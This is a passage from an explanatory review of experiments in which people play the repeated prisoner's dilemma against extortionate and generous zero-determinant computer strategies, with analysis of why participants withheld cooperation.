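# How people respond to extortionate strategies in laboratory games

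## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the extortionate strategy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In the repeated version, the same pair plays many rounds, so each player can respond to what the other did earlier. Researchers have used the repeated game for more than half a century to study how cooperation can last between self-interested parties.

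An extortionate strategy in the repeated game rewards the partner for cooperating but keeps the larger share of every gain. Such strategies were unknown until Press and Dyson (2012) proved that they exist, in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. Since 2014, experimenters have set people against computer programs that play this way. Against one of the harsher programs, a person earns most by cooperating in every round, but the program then earns about twice as much. Some participants accepted this, while others refused and earned less than they could have. Much of the later research concerns why they refused and what would have made them cooperate.

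### The game and its payoffs

Press and Dyson used the payoffs most common in the literature for their examples, and the same payoffs were used in the program experiments. Each cell below lists the row player's points first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So in a single round both players should defect, and both end up with 1. If they take turns exploiting each other over repeated rounds, each alternates between 5 and 0 and averages 2.5 a round, which is less than the 3 each would earn from steady cooperation.

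A player who always defects can never earn less than 1, so what each player gains from dealing with the other is measured from 1. A player's surplus is whatever that player earns above 1.

### One player can set the line

A memory-one strategy is a rule for choosing whether to cooperate based only on the previous round. It consists of an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round. The best-known example is tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move, so the probability of cooperating is 1 after the partner cooperated and 0 after the partner defected. Tit for tat did best in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. If one player uses it in a long game, both players end up with the same average score, however the other plays.

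Press and Dyson found that equal payoffs are one case of a more general result. By choosing the four probabilities suitably, a player can force a straight-line relation between the two players' long-run payoffs. They called the strategies that do this zero-determinant (ZD) strategies, after a step in the algebra. Press found the first of them by accident, as he recalled in Press and Dyson (2012), *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*, a discussion on the website Edge. His search program kept crashing because he had written it on the assumption that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score, which is false against certain opponents.

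Two numbers are enough to describe each relevant line. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, call them the slope and the baseline payoff. The slope is how much the partner's payoff rises when the ZD player's payoff rises by one point. The baseline payoff is what each player earns when their payoffs are equal, which is also what the strategy would earn against a copy of itself.

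An extortionate strategy has its baseline at 1, the payoff for mutual defection, and a slope between 0 and 1:

partner's surplus = slope × extortioner's surplus

With a slope of 1/3, the extortioner gains three points for every point the partner gains. The partner can never outscore the extortioner and can at best tie, at 1 point each. But because the slope is positive, anything that raises the partner's payoff also raises the extortioner's, and both are highest when the partner cooperates in every round.

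A generous strategy has its baseline at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and the same relation runs downwards from there:

partner's shortfall from 3 = slope × generous player's shortfall from 3

For a generous strategy, a slope of 1/3 means that when cooperation breaks down, the generous player loses three points for each point the partner loses. A generous player never earns more than the partner. The partner's best reply is again to cooperate throughout, and then both earn 3.

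A lower slope makes an extortioner greedier, up to a limit. As the slope falls towards 0, the most the extortioner can earn rises towards 13/3, or about 4.33, while the partner's payoff for full cooperation falls back towards 1. At a slope of 0, the partner has no reason to cooperate.

### A worked example

The strong extortioner, a program with a slope of 1/3, defects in the first round and after any round in which the partner defected. After mutual cooperation, it cooperates again with probability 9/13, or about 69%. After a round in which it defected and the partner cooperated, it cooperates with probability 7/13, or about 54%.

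Suppose first that the partner cooperates in every round. Let *x* be the share of rounds in which the program cooperates once the game has settled down. The program cooperates in a given round either because it also did so in the last one (share *x*) and drew the 9/13 chance, or because it did not (share 1 − *x*) and drew the 7/13 chance. So

*x* = (9/13)*x* + (7/13)(1 − *x*)

which gives *x* = 7/11. In 7 rounds of 11 both players earn 3, and in the other 4 the program takes 5 while the partner gets nothing. The program averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or 3.73 a round. The partner averages 21/11, or 1.91.

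A partner who always defects meets a program that always defects, and both earn 1.

If the partner strictly alternates between cooperating and defecting, both players' payoffs lie in between. When the partner cooperates, the program defects because the partner defected the round before, so the program gets 5 and the partner gets 0. In the next round the partner defects, and the program cooperates with probability 7/13. If it cooperates, it gets 0 and the partner gets 5; otherwise both get 1. Over the two rounds, the program's expected total is 5 + 6/13 and the partner's is 41/13, or 2.73 and 1.58 a round.

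The table adds a fourth partner, one who tosses a coin before each move.

| Partner's play | Program earns | Partner earns | Program's surplus | Partner's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 0.91 |
| Alternates | 2.73 | 1.58 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| Tosses a coin | 2.56 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

In every row the partner's surplus is one third of the program's, so all four points fall on a straight line on a graph of one payoff against the other. The alternator and the coin-tosser cooperate equally often, but their points are at different places on the line. The partner's behaviour affects where on the line the payoffs fall but can't move them off it.

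A simple comparison of two quantities, made for each possible outcome of a round, explains this result. The first is how much the program's chance of cooperating changes from that round to the next. The second is how far the program's surplus in that round exceeds three times the partner's.

| Program, partner | Change in the program's cooperation | Program's surplus − 3 × partner's surplus |
|---|---|---|
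| Both cooperate | from 1 to 9/13: −4/13 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Program cooperates, partner defects | from 1 to 0: −13/13 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Program defects, partner cooperates | from 0 to 7/13: +7/13 | 4 + 3 = +7 |
| Both defect | from 0 to 0: 0 | 0 |

The last column is always thirteen times the middle one. Press and Dyson construct an extortioner by choosing the probabilities so that this proportion holds. A cooperation rate must stay between 0 and 1, so it cannot keep rising or falling, and over a long game the changes in the middle column average out to zero. The last column must then also average out to zero, which means the program's average surplus is three times the partner's.

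The argument makes no assumption about how the partner chooses. Press and Dyson proved separately that a partner who remembers the whole game and one who switches tactics from one round to the next both stay on the line. The factor also need not be thirteen. Press and Dyson's example strategy, which cooperates with probabilities 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0, halves every change in the table and enforces the same line.

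In a short game the changes need not cancel completely, but the remainder is small. The strong extortioner defects in the first round, so over sixty rounds its expected surplus is at least three times its partner's and exceeds that by at most 13/60, or about 0.22, points a round. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (Ichinose and Masuda, 2018) derives the equivalent strategies for games in which every round has a fixed chance of being the last. Extortionate strategies exist in those games too, provided that chance is small enough.

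The first two teams to test these strategies on people both used exactly this program and a generous counterpart with the same slope. They were Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. The generous program always cooperates in the first round and after any round in which the partner cooperated. It cooperates with probability 2/11 after the partner exploits it and 4/11 after mutual defection. The 2014 team also used a milder pair of programs with a slope of 2/3. Against a fully cooperative partner, the mild extortioner earns 3.31 and the partner earns 2.54.

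Because the slopes match, the rewards for cooperating are similar. Against the strong generous program, a person who switches from always defecting to always cooperating goes from earning 2.23 points a round to earning 3, a gain of 0.77. Against the strong extortioner, the same switch raises earnings from 1 to 1.91, a gain of 0.91. People who cared only about their own points would therefore have slightly more reason to cooperate with the extortioner.

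### Two predictions about the partner

What a partner will do about an extortioner depends, in Press and Dyson's account, on what sort of partner it is.

One kind of player tries small changes to its own play and keeps those that raise its score, ignoring the other player's score and intentions. Press and Dyson called this an "evolutionary" player. In the Edge discussion, the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected to the word because evolution happens to populations, whereas a single player of this kind merely adapts. Such a player is predicted to give in to extortion. Cooperating a little more raises its score a little, so it cooperates more and more, and the extortioner collects the larger share of each improvement. Press and Dyson simulated such a partner against an extortioner with a slope of 1/5, in ten runs that differed in which parts of its play the partner could change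 most easily. All ten ended with the partner cooperating fully, the extortioner scoring 3.94 and the partner 1.59.

They did not prove that the climb always succeeds, although they thought it likely. The simulated partner also had advantages that people lack. It could calculate exactly which small changes would raise its long-run score, and it took many hundreds of steps. A person sees only a run of fives, threes, ones and zeros, produced partly by chance, and has to guess from them which changes would raise the score.

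The other sort of partner has what Press and Dyson call a theory of mind, meaning that it believes the extortioner has a strategy and can change it. Such a partner may see a reason to refuse by defecting. This hurts both players, but it hurts the extortioner more and might lead it to ask for less. Press and Dyson therefore advised an extortioner with such a partner to watch for signs of refusal and, if they appear, to consider easing its terms, perhaps to an equal split. But if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as they put it, refusing achieves nothing.

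They compared this second situation to the ultimatum game, which Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) had introduced as an experiment thirty years before in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. A proposer receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who wanted only money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer next to nothing.

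Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and that responders refused 16% of offers. The refusal rate is low largely because most offers are decent. Responders commonly refuse poor offers. In *Lower dorsal striatum activation in association with neuroticism*, a study of brain activity during the game, participants refused 57% of offers of three euros out of ten, 76% of offers of two euros and 88% of offers of one euro.

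The strong extortioner's terms fall within that range: when the partner cooperates fully, the surplus is split 75 to 25, between the 7-to-3 and 8-to-2 offers. Refusal also produces losses in the same ratio. When a responder turns down a quarter of the money, the proposer loses three times as much as the responder, just as the strong extortioner loses three points for each point of surplus the partner gives up. If people treat these terms like such an offer, more than half should refuse them.

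The comparison has limits. Participants see points, not surpluses, and the partner's share of total points under full cooperation is 34%, which looks less insulting than 25%. More important, an unfair ultimatum offer is obvious, while an extortioner can't be identified from any single move. As Hilbe and colleagues pointed out in 2014, the unfairness appears only over many rounds, in a strategy that otherwise looks like ordinary conditional cooperation with a slight bias. A person might not notice it, or might notice only that the other player defects rather often.

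The motives for refusing may differ too. In an ultimatum game played once, refusing cannot bring a better offer, so a responder who refuses must object to the unfairness itself or want to punish the proposer. The thinking partner that Press and Dyson describe refuses in the hope of getting better terms later, and would stop after learning that the extortioner cannot change. Someone who refuses out of resentment might continue even then.

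### Why the theory needed human subjects

The mathematics guarantees that a pair's scores will fall on the line whoever the partner is, but it doesn't determine where on the line, and an extortioner's success depends entirely on that. The strong extortioner can earn anything from 1 to 3.73. Against a partner who cooperates at random with a fixed probability, it earns more than 3, the payoff each player gets when both always cooperate, only if that probability exceeds two thirds. An extortioner whose partners mostly refuse to cooperate will outscore each of them but still earn less than a generous program whose partners start cooperating.

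Press and Dyson relied on algebra and simulated partners, so their work could not establish whether people give in to extortion or refuse. Their theory predicts that a player who only adjusts toward higher payoffs will give in, and that one who also considers the opponent's strategy might refuse. People resemble both types, since they learn from their payoffs but also wonder what the other player is trying to do and whether it will change course. The theory does not predict how someone who combines the two will respond.

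Using a program as the extortioner also let experimenters tell whether a player who defected was sacrificing earnings. This is hard to tell when two people play each other, because it depends on what the other player would have done in later rounds. For instance, defecting is the best reply to someone who always defects. Against an extortionate program with known probabilities of cooperating, a player is certain to earn more in the long run by cooperating, and experimenters can calculate how much the player gave up with each refusal.

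## The 2014 experiment: sixty rounds against an undisclosed program

Hilbe and colleagues ran the first published experiment in which people faced extortionate programs. They recruited sixty volunteers from a first-year biology course and tested them in ten groups of six at the universities of Kiel and Hamburg in November and December 2013. Each volunteer played sixty rounds against one of four programs. Sixteen faced the strong extortioner, 14 the mild extortioner, 14 the mild generous program and 16 the strong generous program. The experimenters assigned the programs to seats at random but included all four in every session.

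One point was worth ten euro cents, so a round of mutual cooperation paid each player 30 cents and a round of mutual defection paid 10 cents. Everyone also received €10 for taking part. After about an hour, people who had played against the strong extortioner went home with an average of €17.65, compared with €26.78 for those who had faced the strong generous program.

### What the participants knew

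Participants sat behind opaque partitions, each with a laptop, and were not allowed to talk to one another. They played under the names of moons. The two options were labeled only C and D on the screen. Participants saw the payoff table every time they chose, and after each round the screen showed both players' choices and payments.

According to the instructions, each participant would play many rounds with the same randomly assigned co-player. The instructions did not mention that the game would last exactly sixty rounds or that the co-player was a program. They didn't describe the co-player as a person either, but participants had good reason to assume that they were playing against someone in the room. Five other students there were doing the same task, the instructions mentioned "the decision of others", and the outcome of a round appeared only after all players had confirmed that they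 were ready.

A participant who assumed this could also hope to get better terms by defecting, like the thinking partner that Press and Dyson described, but each program kept the same probabilities to the end.

### What the programs and the people earned

The table gives average earnings per round in cents. The cooperation rates for the separate programs come from a reanalysis of the data by McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*. The last two columns give each side's expected earnings if the person always cooperated.

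| Program | Program earned | Person earned | Person's cooperation rate | Program, if person always cooperates | Person, if person always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 19.2 | 12.8 | 29.6% | 37.3 | 19.1 |
| Mild extortion | 20.8 | 16.5 | 39.5% | 33.1 | 25.4 |
| Mild generosity | 23.5 | 26.0 | 64.8% | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Strong generosity | 23.7 | 28.0 | 70.3% | 30.0 | 30.0 |

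The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners and the generous programs earned less, as the mathematics requires. Hilbe and colleagues wrote in their abstract that extortioners succeeded against each of their opponents, which is true of 29 of the 30 games. In the other game, against the mild extortioner, both sides averaged 10.5 cents. The person and the program each cooperated once in the sixty rounds, at different times, so each exploited the other once.

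The averages also lie close to the predicted lines. The strong extortioner's surplus over mutual defection was 9.2 cents and its partners' surplus was 2.8 cents, a ratio of 3.3, which is within the small margin that theory allows for a game of sixty rounds. Individual games deviated more because the programs choose partly at random. For example, two people each cooperated in 22 rounds against the strong extortioner, and the program averaged 22.0 cents in both games. The predicted line gives 14.0 cents for each person, but one earned 12.8 and the other 17.0.

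People did not cooperate enough for the extortioners to earn close to their maximum. The strong extortioner earned 19.2 cents a round, about half of the 37.3 cents it would have earned from a fully cooperative partner. Its surplus over the mutual-defection payoff was about a third of the surplus that full cooperation would have given it.

Both extortioners earned less than both generous programs, though they would have earned more if everyone had cooperated fully. Hilbe and colleagues pooled the two programs of each kind and found that the generous programs averaged 23.6 cents and the extortionate ones 19.9, a difference of more than 18% (p = 0.011).

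None of the thirty extortionate programs averaged as much as 30 cents, the payoff for steady mutual cooperation. The most successful one averaged 28.0 cents against a person who cooperated in 37 of the sixty rounds (62%). Against a partner who cooperates at random, the strong extortioner earns more than 30 cents only if the partner cooperates in more than two thirds of the rounds. Fourteen of the thirty generous programs averaged more than 28.0 cents, and five of those averaged 30.0 because the person cooperated in every round.

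The strong generous program earned an average of 23.7 cents a round, but it was less reliable than that average suggests. Nine of the 16 people who faced it cooperated in at least 55 of the 60 rounds. Five others cooperated in only 12 to 17 rounds and exploited the program's willingness to cooperate again. Those five earned between 22.7 and 27.3 cents a round, while the program earned between 11.3 and 15.2, less than the typical extortioner did.

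### How cooperation changed over the sixty rounds

Overall, people cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and in 67.7% against the generous ones (p < 0.001).

McAvoy and colleagues found that people cooperated 31.3% of the time in the first three rounds against both the strong extortioner and the strong generous program. By the last three rounds, the rate was 33.3% against the extortioner and 85.4% against the generous program. Initial cooperation rates against the two mild programs were also similar enough that the pooled curves start between 30% and 40%.

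| Programs | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds | Test of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both extortionate programs | 30.3% | 39.7% | p = 0.258 |
| Both generous programs | 53.0% | 76.0% | p = 0.002 |

Much of the gap in cooperation opened within the first ten rounds, and it widened after that. People came to cooperate much more often against the generous programs, but the increase against the extortionate programs was small enough to be due to chance.

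Individuals varied a good deal around these averages. In the last ten rounds, 4 of the 30 people facing an extortioner cooperated every time and 10 never cooperated. The other 16 were still cooperating in some rounds and defecting in others. Of the 30 people facing a generous program, 19 cooperated every time and one never did.

In a questionnaire after the game, the four full cooperators said they had wanted to establish mutual cooperation. Most of them realised that the other player was somewhat more selfish than they were, but they cooperated anyway.

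Hilbe and colleagues also found that, across all four programs, people cooperated in 81.1% of rounds when the program had cooperated in the previous round and in 22.0% when it had defected. The rate after cooperation hardly varied, from 77.6% against the mild extortioner to 83.1% against the mild generous program. The rate after defection varied somewhat more, from 19.1% against the strong extortioner to 35.1% against the strong generous program.

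The programs gave people very different numbers of cooperative moves to respond to. In the first 59 rounds, the strong extortioner cooperated 17% of the time and the strong generous program 79%. These frequencies also depended on what people did, since the strong extortioner never cooperated in the round after its partner defected. A person who started by defecting met only defection until they first cooperated, and they earned nothing in that round.

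### Withholding cooperation as costly punishment

In many experiments on cooperation, participants can pay to reduce someone else's income, which researchers call costly punishment. The 2014 experiment had no such option, but Hilbe and colleagues argued that withholding cooperation served the same purpose.

The researchers estimated the size of the effect by fitting a straight line relating earnings to how often people cooperated. When a person's cooperation rate was ten percentage points lower, or six rounds out of sixty, the strong extortioner earned 2.9 cents less per round and the person earned 1.1 cents less. Over the whole game, that comes to about €1.74 for the program and €0.66 for the person.

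Dividing 2.9 by 1.1 gives a ratio of about 2.6, which Hilbe and colleagues remarked is close to the values typically used in experiments on costly punishment. The program's design produces a ratio of about this size whatever the students intended, so the ratio doesn't show that they were punishing the extortioner as participants in those experiments punish free-riders.

The strong extortioner's slope of 1/3 means that, on average over a long game, it loses three cents for every cent its partner gives up. This ratio holds whether the person defects out of anger, by mistake or after tossing a coin. The fitted ratio was 2.6 rather than 3 because chance moved some of the sixteen pairs off the expected line.

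The other three programs provide a check. Their slopes imply different ratios, and the fitted ratios differ accordingly.

| Program | Program's loss from a 10-point cut (cents) | Person's loss (cents) | Fitted ratio | Ratio implied by the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Mild extortion | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mild generosity | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Strong generosity | 2.2 | 0.6 | 3.7 | 3 |

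The strong generous program has the highest ratio in the table. Its partners earned at least as much as it did, so they had no unfairness to punish. Those who withheld cooperation were mostly taking advantage of the program, but by this ratio they look like the most effective punishers in the experiment.

In the experiments that Hilbe and colleagues used for comparison, the ratio isn't a finding about people either, because the experimenters chose it. It measures how effective punishment is, and Nikiforakis and Normann (2007), in *A comparative statics analysis of punishment in public-good experiments*, set it at several levels. In such experiments, members of a group decide how much to contribute to a common pool, and some versions then let them pay to punish one another. Contributions rose steadily as punishment became more effective, but below a certain level of effectiveness, punishment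 could not stop cooperation from declining.

Read this way, the 2.6 still means that a student who refused to cooperate with the strong extortioner did it nearly three times as much damage as he or she suffered. The mild extortioner was harder to hurt, since each cent of damage cost the student about two thirds of a cent. If people weighed damage against cost, they should have refused the mild extortioner less often. They did cooperate with it somewhat more, 39.5% of the time compared with 29.6% for the strong one. But the mild extortioner also offered better terms and cooperated more readily, and with 14 and 16 people in the two groups, a difference this size could easily be chance.

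Persistent refusal to cooperate was certainly costly, since it lowered a person's expected earnings, but earnings alone can't show that it was "punishment", which implies an intention to penalize the other player. Someone who never discovered that cooperating would earn them more would have the same earnings as someone who knew this and refused on principle. Researchers have proposed fairness, reciprocity and slow learning as explanations for the refusal.

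### What "subdued" and "finally punished" mean

The title of the 2014 paper has extortion subduing its human players and then being punished. Both halves can be put in numbers.

Of the thirty extortionate programs, 29 outscored the person they played. Most people also let the program earn more than it would have from mutual defection, which paid 10 cents a round. The strong extortioner earned nearly twice that. People accepted small gains of their own over mutual defection, 2.8 cents a round against the strong extortioner and 6.5 against the mild one.

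The punishment is the money the programs did not make. The strong extortioner earned 18.1 cents a round less than it would have with full cooperation, or nearly €11 less over sixty rounds. Its partners each earned 6.3 cents a round less, or a little under €4 in all. People who faced the mild extortioner gave up more, about 8.9 cents a round or €5.30 in all, because cooperating with it would have paid them better. The gap between the extortioners and the generous programs was smaller, with the extortioners earning about 3.7 cents a round less on average.

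*Extortioners are only temporarily successful* (2014), the Max Planck Society's press release about the experiment, describes extortioners doing well at first, until most people sooner or later notice that the other player is acting in bad faith and stop cooperating. That sequence is harder to find in the data. Manfred Milinski, one of the experimenters, recalled in the release that many participants came out extremely frustrated, with "real feelings of hatred towards their unknown opponent".

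Cooperation with the extortioners rose from about 30% at the start to about 40% at the end. It would have fallen if most people had cooperated at first and then rebelled. Some people may well have done so, and by the last ten rounds a third were refusing to cooperate at all. The extortioners lost out mainly because they did not get the growth in cooperation that the generous programs got, and this was already costing them money in the first ten rounds.

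According to the press release, punishment would probably make a real extortioner give in, but a mindless computer strategy cannot give in. The experiment could not test how a real extortioner would respond to punishment, because the 2014 programs never changed their strategies.

### How much sixty students can establish

With 14 or 16 people per program, some results are much firmer than others. The difference in cooperation between the two strong programs is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). McAvoy and colleagues found a smaller difference between the two mild programs, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.063).

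The evidence that generosity earns more is even weaker when the strong and mild programs are considered separately. Hilbe and colleagues tested only the pooled programs, but they published the earnings from every game. Applying the same test to those earnings gives a p-value of about 0.035 for the strong programs and about 0.14 for the mild ones, so the experiment does not firmly establish whether mild extortion earns less than mild generosity. Wang and colleagues later repeated the sixty-round game with the two strong programs, again undisclosed, with 32 people facing each. The generous program again earned more.

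The students were also an unusually uniform group of first-year biologists at two universities in northern Germany, and they played for small sums. A student who refused the strong extortioner in every round could expect to earn about €16 over an hour, about €5.45 less than by always cooperating. We don't know how many would have refused if it had cost them a week's rent.

The experiment did not have students play one another or include a program such as tit for tat that treats both sides alike, so it is unclear how far the 34% cooperation rate falls below how often these students would have cooperated with an ordinary partner. The comparison with the generous programs probably exaggerates the shortfall, because those programs opened with cooperation and kept returning to it after the person defected, which few human partners would do as readily.

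## Why people hold back: fairness, reciprocity or slow learning

Researchers have offered three explanations for why people cooperate so little with extortioners when cooperating would earn them more.

Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal outcomes strong enough that people will give up money to avoid them. Against the strong extortioner, the two sides can expect equal earnings only if the person never cooperates. If the person always cooperates, the program earns 18.2 cents more per round than the person does, so someone who dislikes that gap should hold back. Against a generous program, the gap closes as the person cooperates more, so the same person has a reason to cooperate in every round.

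Conditional cooperators repay the other player's last move in kind. They don't have to compare earnings or even notice that the terms are unfair. They cooperate about as often as the other player does, which means rarely with an extortioner and often with a generous program.

The remaining possibility is that people want only money but don't learn in time how to get it. If so, they should cooperate more with an extortioner as they gain experience, and do so at once if someone tells them what each way of playing earns.

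Fairness, reciprocity or slow learning could each explain why the students in the 2014 experiment cooperated half as often with the extortionate programs as with the generous ones. Telling these explanations apart requires more detailed evidence, such as how people reacted to single moves and how their behaviour changed over the game.

### Repaying the last move

The main evidence for conditional cooperation comes from Hilbe and colleagues, who found that people cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. If everyone cooperated at exactly those two rates throughout, whichever program they faced, each program's known probabilities would determine how often they cooperated over a long game.

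| Program | Cooperation rate if everyone followed the 81/22 rule | Actual cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 33% | 29.6% |
| Mild extortion | 42% | 39.5% |
| Mild generosity | 60% | 64.8% |
| Strong generosity | 65% | 70.3% |

The two percentages come from the same games, so they would agree to some extent anyway. Still, a single rule that doesn't use earnings ranks the four programs correctly and comes within about five percentage points for each.

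The rule fits the start of the game less well. The strong generous program always cooperates in the first round, so people who repaid cooperation 81% of the time would mostly have cooperated in the second. Over the first three rounds, they would have cooperated 54% of the time if a third of them had cooperated in the first round, and 38% even if none had. The actual rate was 31%, the same as against the strong extortioner, which opens by defecting. Sixteen people making three choices each is a small sample, but it suggests that the students did not start with a habit of repaying cooperation this reliably. They seem to have learned it as they played.

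The two percentages could also arise without anyone reacting to the program's last move. If half the people facing the strong extortioner always cooperated and the other half always defected, the program would cooperate only with the first half, so people would cooperate 100% of the time after it cooperated. It would defect in 4 out of 11 rounds with the cooperators and in every round with the defectors, so people would cooperate 27% of the time after it defected. This pattern would look much like conditional cooperation. Late in the game, some real participants always cooperated and more never did.

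The extortioner's randomness offers a way around this problem. After a person cooperates, the program chooses its next move at random, with odds that do not depend on who is playing. So among people with the same outcome in one round, any difference between what they do after the program cooperates in the next and after it defects must be a reaction to that move. The round-by-round choices from 2014 would allow this comparison.

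### Dislike of unequal outcomes

In the questionnaire after the game, more than half of the students said a wish for equality had affected their decisions. Hilbe and colleagues suggest this wish may have been an important reason for the extortioners' poor results. But half of the sixty students had played against generous programs, where full cooperation brings both equal earnings and the most money, so they could name equality as a motive without having given up any money for it. Students who had refused to give in to an extortioner may also have cited fairness because it sounded better than admitting they were confused.

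McAvoy and colleagues tried to infer the motive from the students' choices by comparing them with those of two kinds of simulated learner. Both kinds start with a memory-one strategy and repeatedly consider a small random change to it, shifting a probability of cooperating by at most 0.1. One kind keeps or rejects each change based only on its own earnings, and the other also takes fairness into account.

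The selfish learner keeps a change if it raises the learner's own long-run payoff, whatever it does to the other player.

The other rule, which McAvoy and colleagues call fairness-mediated team learning, chooses between two tests each time. Under the efficiency test, the learner keeps a change if it raises the two players' combined payoff. Under the fairness test, the learner keeps it if it narrows the gap between their payoffs. The current gap determines how likely the learner is to use each test:

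chance of using the efficiency test = exp(−gap² / 2σ²)

σ is the learner's tolerance for inequality. The learner always uses the efficiency test when the payoffs are equal, 61% of the time when the gap between them equals σ, and 14% of the time when the gap is twice σ. As the gap grows, the learner puts more weight on narrowing it.

Cooperating more with the strong generous program raises the combined payoff and narrows the gap, so it passes both tests. With the strong extortioner the tests conflict, because cooperating more raises the combined payoff but gives the program three extra cents for each extra cent the person earns. A learner that starts from mutual defection, where there is no gap, begins to cooperate because doing so raises the combined payoff. As the gap grows, the learner cuts back to satisfy the fairness test, so it stops short of full cooperation.

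The two programs give a selfish learner the same incentive to cooperate, because their slopes match. In 1,000 simulated runs of each rule, the learner began by cooperating 35% of the time after every outcome and then had 100 opportunities to revise its strategy. As McAvoy and colleagues had expected, the selfish learners came to cooperate equally with both programs. The learners that also weighed fairness cooperated fully only with the generous one.

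The students behaved more like the second kind. Their cooperation with the strong generous program rose to 85.4%, an increase unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). With the strong extortioner, their cooperation ended at 33.3%, almost where it began (p = 0.726).

McAvoy and colleagues also point to the mild programs, where money and equality conflict less. A person who always cooperates earns only 7.7 cents a round less than the mild extortioner, and cooperation differed by 25 percentage points between the two mild programs, compared with 41 for the strong ones. But the 81/22 rule also produces a smaller difference for the mild programs (18 points, compared with 32 for the strong ones), so this pattern does not favour fairness over conditional cooperation.

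They add that the difference between extortion and generosity disappears when people know they face a computer. In the experiment they cite, by Wang and colleagues, it disappeared only in games of 500 rounds. People who knew but played 60 rounds still cooperated less with the extortioner.

Caring about fairness isn't always a handicap. McAvoy and colleagues also had simulated learners play each other in a simple prisoner's dilemma, where a player who cooperates gives up one point and the other player gets two. Two selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation in only about 6% of runs, and most pairs got stuck in mutual defection. When one of the two weighed fairness and efficiency, most pairs ended up cooperating. The fair-minded learner tries cooperating and continues only on terms that make it worthwhile for the selfish learner to cooperate too, and the selfish learner adjusts. This works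 only if the partner can adjust. The 2014 programs couldn't, so students who held out for a fair share were using a sensible approach against an opponent they could not influence.

One weakness of the comparison between the two rules is that it assumes a selfish learner who can always tell whether a change would raise their long-run earnings. McAvoy and colleagues note that this learner needs to know only the direction of the effect, not its size, but a student would struggle to work out even the direction. A student who cooperates at random in 35% of rounds against the strong extortioner would earn about 1 cent more a round by cooperating in 45%. But earnings in individual rounds jump between 0, 10, 30 and 50 cents, so after thirty rounds at each rate, the better rate would be ahead only about six times in ten. Even if this selfish learner describes the students poorly, they could still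 be selfish people who learn less well.

### A learner that sees only its own earnings

Spanknebel and Pawelzik, two physicists at the University of Bremen, had already modelled such people in *Dynamics of Human Cooperation in Economic Games* (2015). They tried to reproduce the 2014 results without giving the modelled players any motive of fairness or punishment.

The simulated player has two probabilities of cooperating, one for rounds after the program cooperated and one for rounds after it defected. After each round, the probability just used rises if the player cooperated and falls if it defected, in proportion to the money the player earned in that round. For example, a player that defects and earns 50 cents becomes more likely to defect in the same situation. The change does not depend on what another choice would have earned, what the player could earn in later rounds or what the program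 earned.

This is enough to trap many players in mutual defection with the strong extortioner. After both defect, the extortioner always defects again. A player who also defects earns 10 cents, which strengthens the tendency to defect, while a player who cooperates earns nothing, so the tendency to cooperate does not grow. The player drifts toward always answering defection with defection, and then neither side cooperates again.

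With the strong generous program, most simulated players drift toward always answering cooperation with cooperation. The program does the same, so mutual cooperation lasts once it starts.

Spanknebel and Pawelzik simulated 10,201 players. Cooperation began at 47% with both kinds of program, then rose to 76% with the generous one and fell to 24% with the extortionate one. The model also reproduces individuals' movement to opposite extremes, with some always cooperating by the end and others never cooperating. The researchers also used each student's first ten rounds to predict the last ten, and the predictions were related to what the students did, but stable differences in how much people care about fairness would also produce such a relation.

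McAvoy and colleagues said their predictions hold regardless of exactly how people learn. The Bremen model is a counterexample, because its players respond only to their own earnings and still come to treat the two kinds of program differently.

The learning explanation isn't entirely free of social motives, because Spanknebel and Pawelzik assumed that people already tend to repay moves in kind. Each player starts with a 45% to 100% probability of cooperating after the opponent cooperates, and a 0% to 45% probability after the opponent defects. A player with average values, 72.5% and 22.5%, who never learned would cooperate in about 31% of rounds with the strong extortioner and 56% with the strong generous program. Conditional cooperation therefore produces a good part of the difference between the two programs before learning begins.

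The model's learning rates also favour cooperation, because a payment changes the probability three times as much after cooperating as after defecting. Spanknebel and Pawelzik say that the model can explain the results without this bias, but that including it improved the predictions for individual students. They describe the bias as equivalent to placing extra value on mutual cooperation, which is a social preference.

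Simulated cooperation with extortioners falls by half, whereas the students' cooperation stayed flat or rose slightly. The model reproduces the difference between the programs, but not how cooperation changed during the extortion games.

### Were the two programs equally easy to learn?

Hilbe and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that slow learning explains why people hold back. The extortionate and generous strategies were equally complex and offered comparable rewards for cooperating, so a student who had trouble learning one should have had as much trouble with the other.

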